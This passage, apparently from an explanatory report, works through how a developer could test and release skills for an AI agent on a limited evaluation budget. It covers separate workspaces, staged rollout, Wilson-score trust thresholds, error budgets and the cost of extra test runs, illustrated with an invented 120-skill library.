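Separate workspaces make the agent less useful to people whose tasks cross them. Someone who wants to read a contract, check a customer's record and send an email may find that the three skills are in different workspaces. Even a perfect division could keep at most 240 of the 300 pairs that users had combined in the earlier example. The most useful pairs may also be among the riskiest, since office work often involves reading a private file and then sending something. A developer who separated all the skills that read files from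 all those that send data would have fewer pairs to test but a much less useful agent.

Workspaces can overlap, which solves part of this problem. If session logs show that people often need five particular skills together, the developer can create another workspace for them. It adds at most ten new pairs, about two of them flagged, so testing it takes about 45 runs. The developer can decide whether the convenience is worth $45 plus the time needed to write the tasks. The 120 runs left in the budget would be enough to test two such workspaces.

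Separate workspaces prevent combinations only if data can't move between them. If two workspaces share a folder or the agent's memory, a customer list saved in one could end up in an email sent from the other. A person could also copy the list across, but would at least know they had done so. The developer should give each workspace its own storage and ask for approval when data moves between them.

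### Releasing in stages

A staged release starts with a small group of users and expands if few problems appear. It can provide far more evidence than the tests the budget covers. Suppose people would use a new skill 10,000 times a week, and a fault makes it fail in 1% of uses. Twenty test runs have only an 18% chance of revealing the fault. Releasing the skill to 5% of users would produce about 500 uses in the first week, which have a 99.3% chance of revealing it. About five of those uses would fail, compared with 100 if everyone had the skill.

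The failures help only if someone notices them and can act on them. The checklist from Huo and colleagues covers both. Before release, the developer sets acceptance criteria, tests the whole agent in a realistic copy of the live system and decides how to reverse the change. After release, automatic alerts flag unusual sequences of tool calls, experts read a sample of runs, and each user complaint is linked to the record of the run it concerns.

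*Learning by Doing* gives a rule for when to trust a skill that is already in use. It takes the 95% confidence interval for the skill's success rate, calculated by a method called the Wilson score, and treats the skill as established once the lower end reaches a chosen threshold. If every use has succeeded, the lower end is

**uses ÷ (uses + 3.84).**

Reaching 90% takes 35 successful uses, and reaching 95% takes 73. A popular skill could accumulate that many in an hour, while a skill for annual tax returns might take years.

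Releasing a skill in stages moves some of the testing onto users, who may lose time or money. Li notes that judging skills by their use can let in harmful ones before enough evidence accumulates. Stages are still better than releasing the skill to everyone at once, which would expose more people to the same faults. They are harder to defend if the developer uses them to avoid tests it could afford. Asking for volunteers helps, but a skill could still leak the private data of someone who didn't volunteer.

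Staged release is also poor at finding rare combinations. If two skills appear together in only five sessions per release, a stage that covers 5% of sessions has a 23% chance of including any of those five. The first serious failure might occur long after the developer has released the pair to everyone.

Site reliability engineering, a practice Google developed for running large online services, uses an error budget to decide when failures in use should stop further releases. If a team's target is for 99.9% of requests to succeed, its error budget is the remaining 0.1%. The team can keep releasing changes until failures exceed that budget, and then it typically stops adding features and works on reliability.

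For a skill library with 10,000 sessions a month and a target success rate of 99%, the error budget would be 100 failed sessions. If 100 sessions had failed by the middle of the month, the developer would release no new skills until the success rate improved. A formatting error and a lost payment each count as one failure, so the developer could measure losses in dollars instead. Neither method works well for a failure so serious that even one would be too many.

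An error budget also shows how strict pre-release tests need to be. Taneja and Weber point out that an agent with a 0.5% failure rate would fail five times on average in 1,000 unattended actions, and would have a 99.3% chance of failing at least once. If the developer can accept an average of only one failure in those 1,000 actions, the failure rate must be no more than 0.1%. Showing that at 95% confidence takes 2,995 runs without a failure, or half the evaluation budget for one skill.

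### Buying more runs

The budget of 6,000 runs is a choice. Testing all 120 skills and every flagged pair would take 36,580 runs, or about $37,000 at a dollar a run. That is a lot for one person's hobby project but not for a company whose agent handles customer records.

A pair's expected loss roughly indicates whether the pair is worth testing. Twenty runs cost $20 and have an 18% chance of revealing a fault that appears in 1% of runs. If the developer can fix any fault it finds, the test is worth buying when the expected loss from such a fault is more than about $110. The two invented pairs ranked earlier had expected losses of $10,000 and $250 per release, so both tests would be worth buying. A developer facing such losses should increase the budget before removing skills.

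This calculation can still lead to too little testing, because the developer may count only its own losses. If a leak costs the developer $50 in support time but costs customers $10,000, a developer who counts only the $50 won't pay for the test. That is a reason for registries or large customers to set minimum standards.

More money doesn't raise the limit very far, however. Once testing pairs takes up most of the runs, the limit grows roughly with the square root of the budget. Doubling the runs raises it from 44 skills to 65 when the developer tests flagged pairs. People also have to read the failures. If 10% of 36,580 runs failed and each failure took five minutes to read, reading them all would take about 300 hours. Using generated tasks would save time on writing tasks but wouldn't reduce the time spent reading failures.

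Much of the testing only has to be done once, as long as the model stays the same. After the first 36,580 runs, a release that edits 12 skills would need about 6,540 runs to retest those skills and their flagged pairs, which is only slightly more than the current budget. A new model would require the full set of runs again.

### A limit for the invented library

These approaches work better together than alone. The developer could keep all 120 skills, divide them into the 24 workspaces and require approval when data moves between workspaces. Payments above a set amount would always need approval, whatever the test results. The developer would release new skills to a small group of users first and use an error budget to decide when to pause new releases.

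In an ordinary release with 12 edited skills, testing those skills and their flagged pairs takes about 700 runs. The remaining 5,300 runs can cover the fixed regression set, random checks and extra runs for the riskiest skills. In this case, the evaluation budget doesn't limit the size of the library.

The evaluation budget limits how quickly the developer can move to a new model. Retesting one workspace takes 200 runs for its five skills and about 45 for its flagged pairs. If the developer sets aside 1,500 runs for random checks, the other 4,500 are enough to retest 18 of the 24 workspaces. The remaining six could stay on the old model until the next release, if that model is still available. If it isn't, the developer has to pay for another 1,470 runs, require approval for irreversible actions in those six workspaces, or switch the workspaces off until their tests are done.
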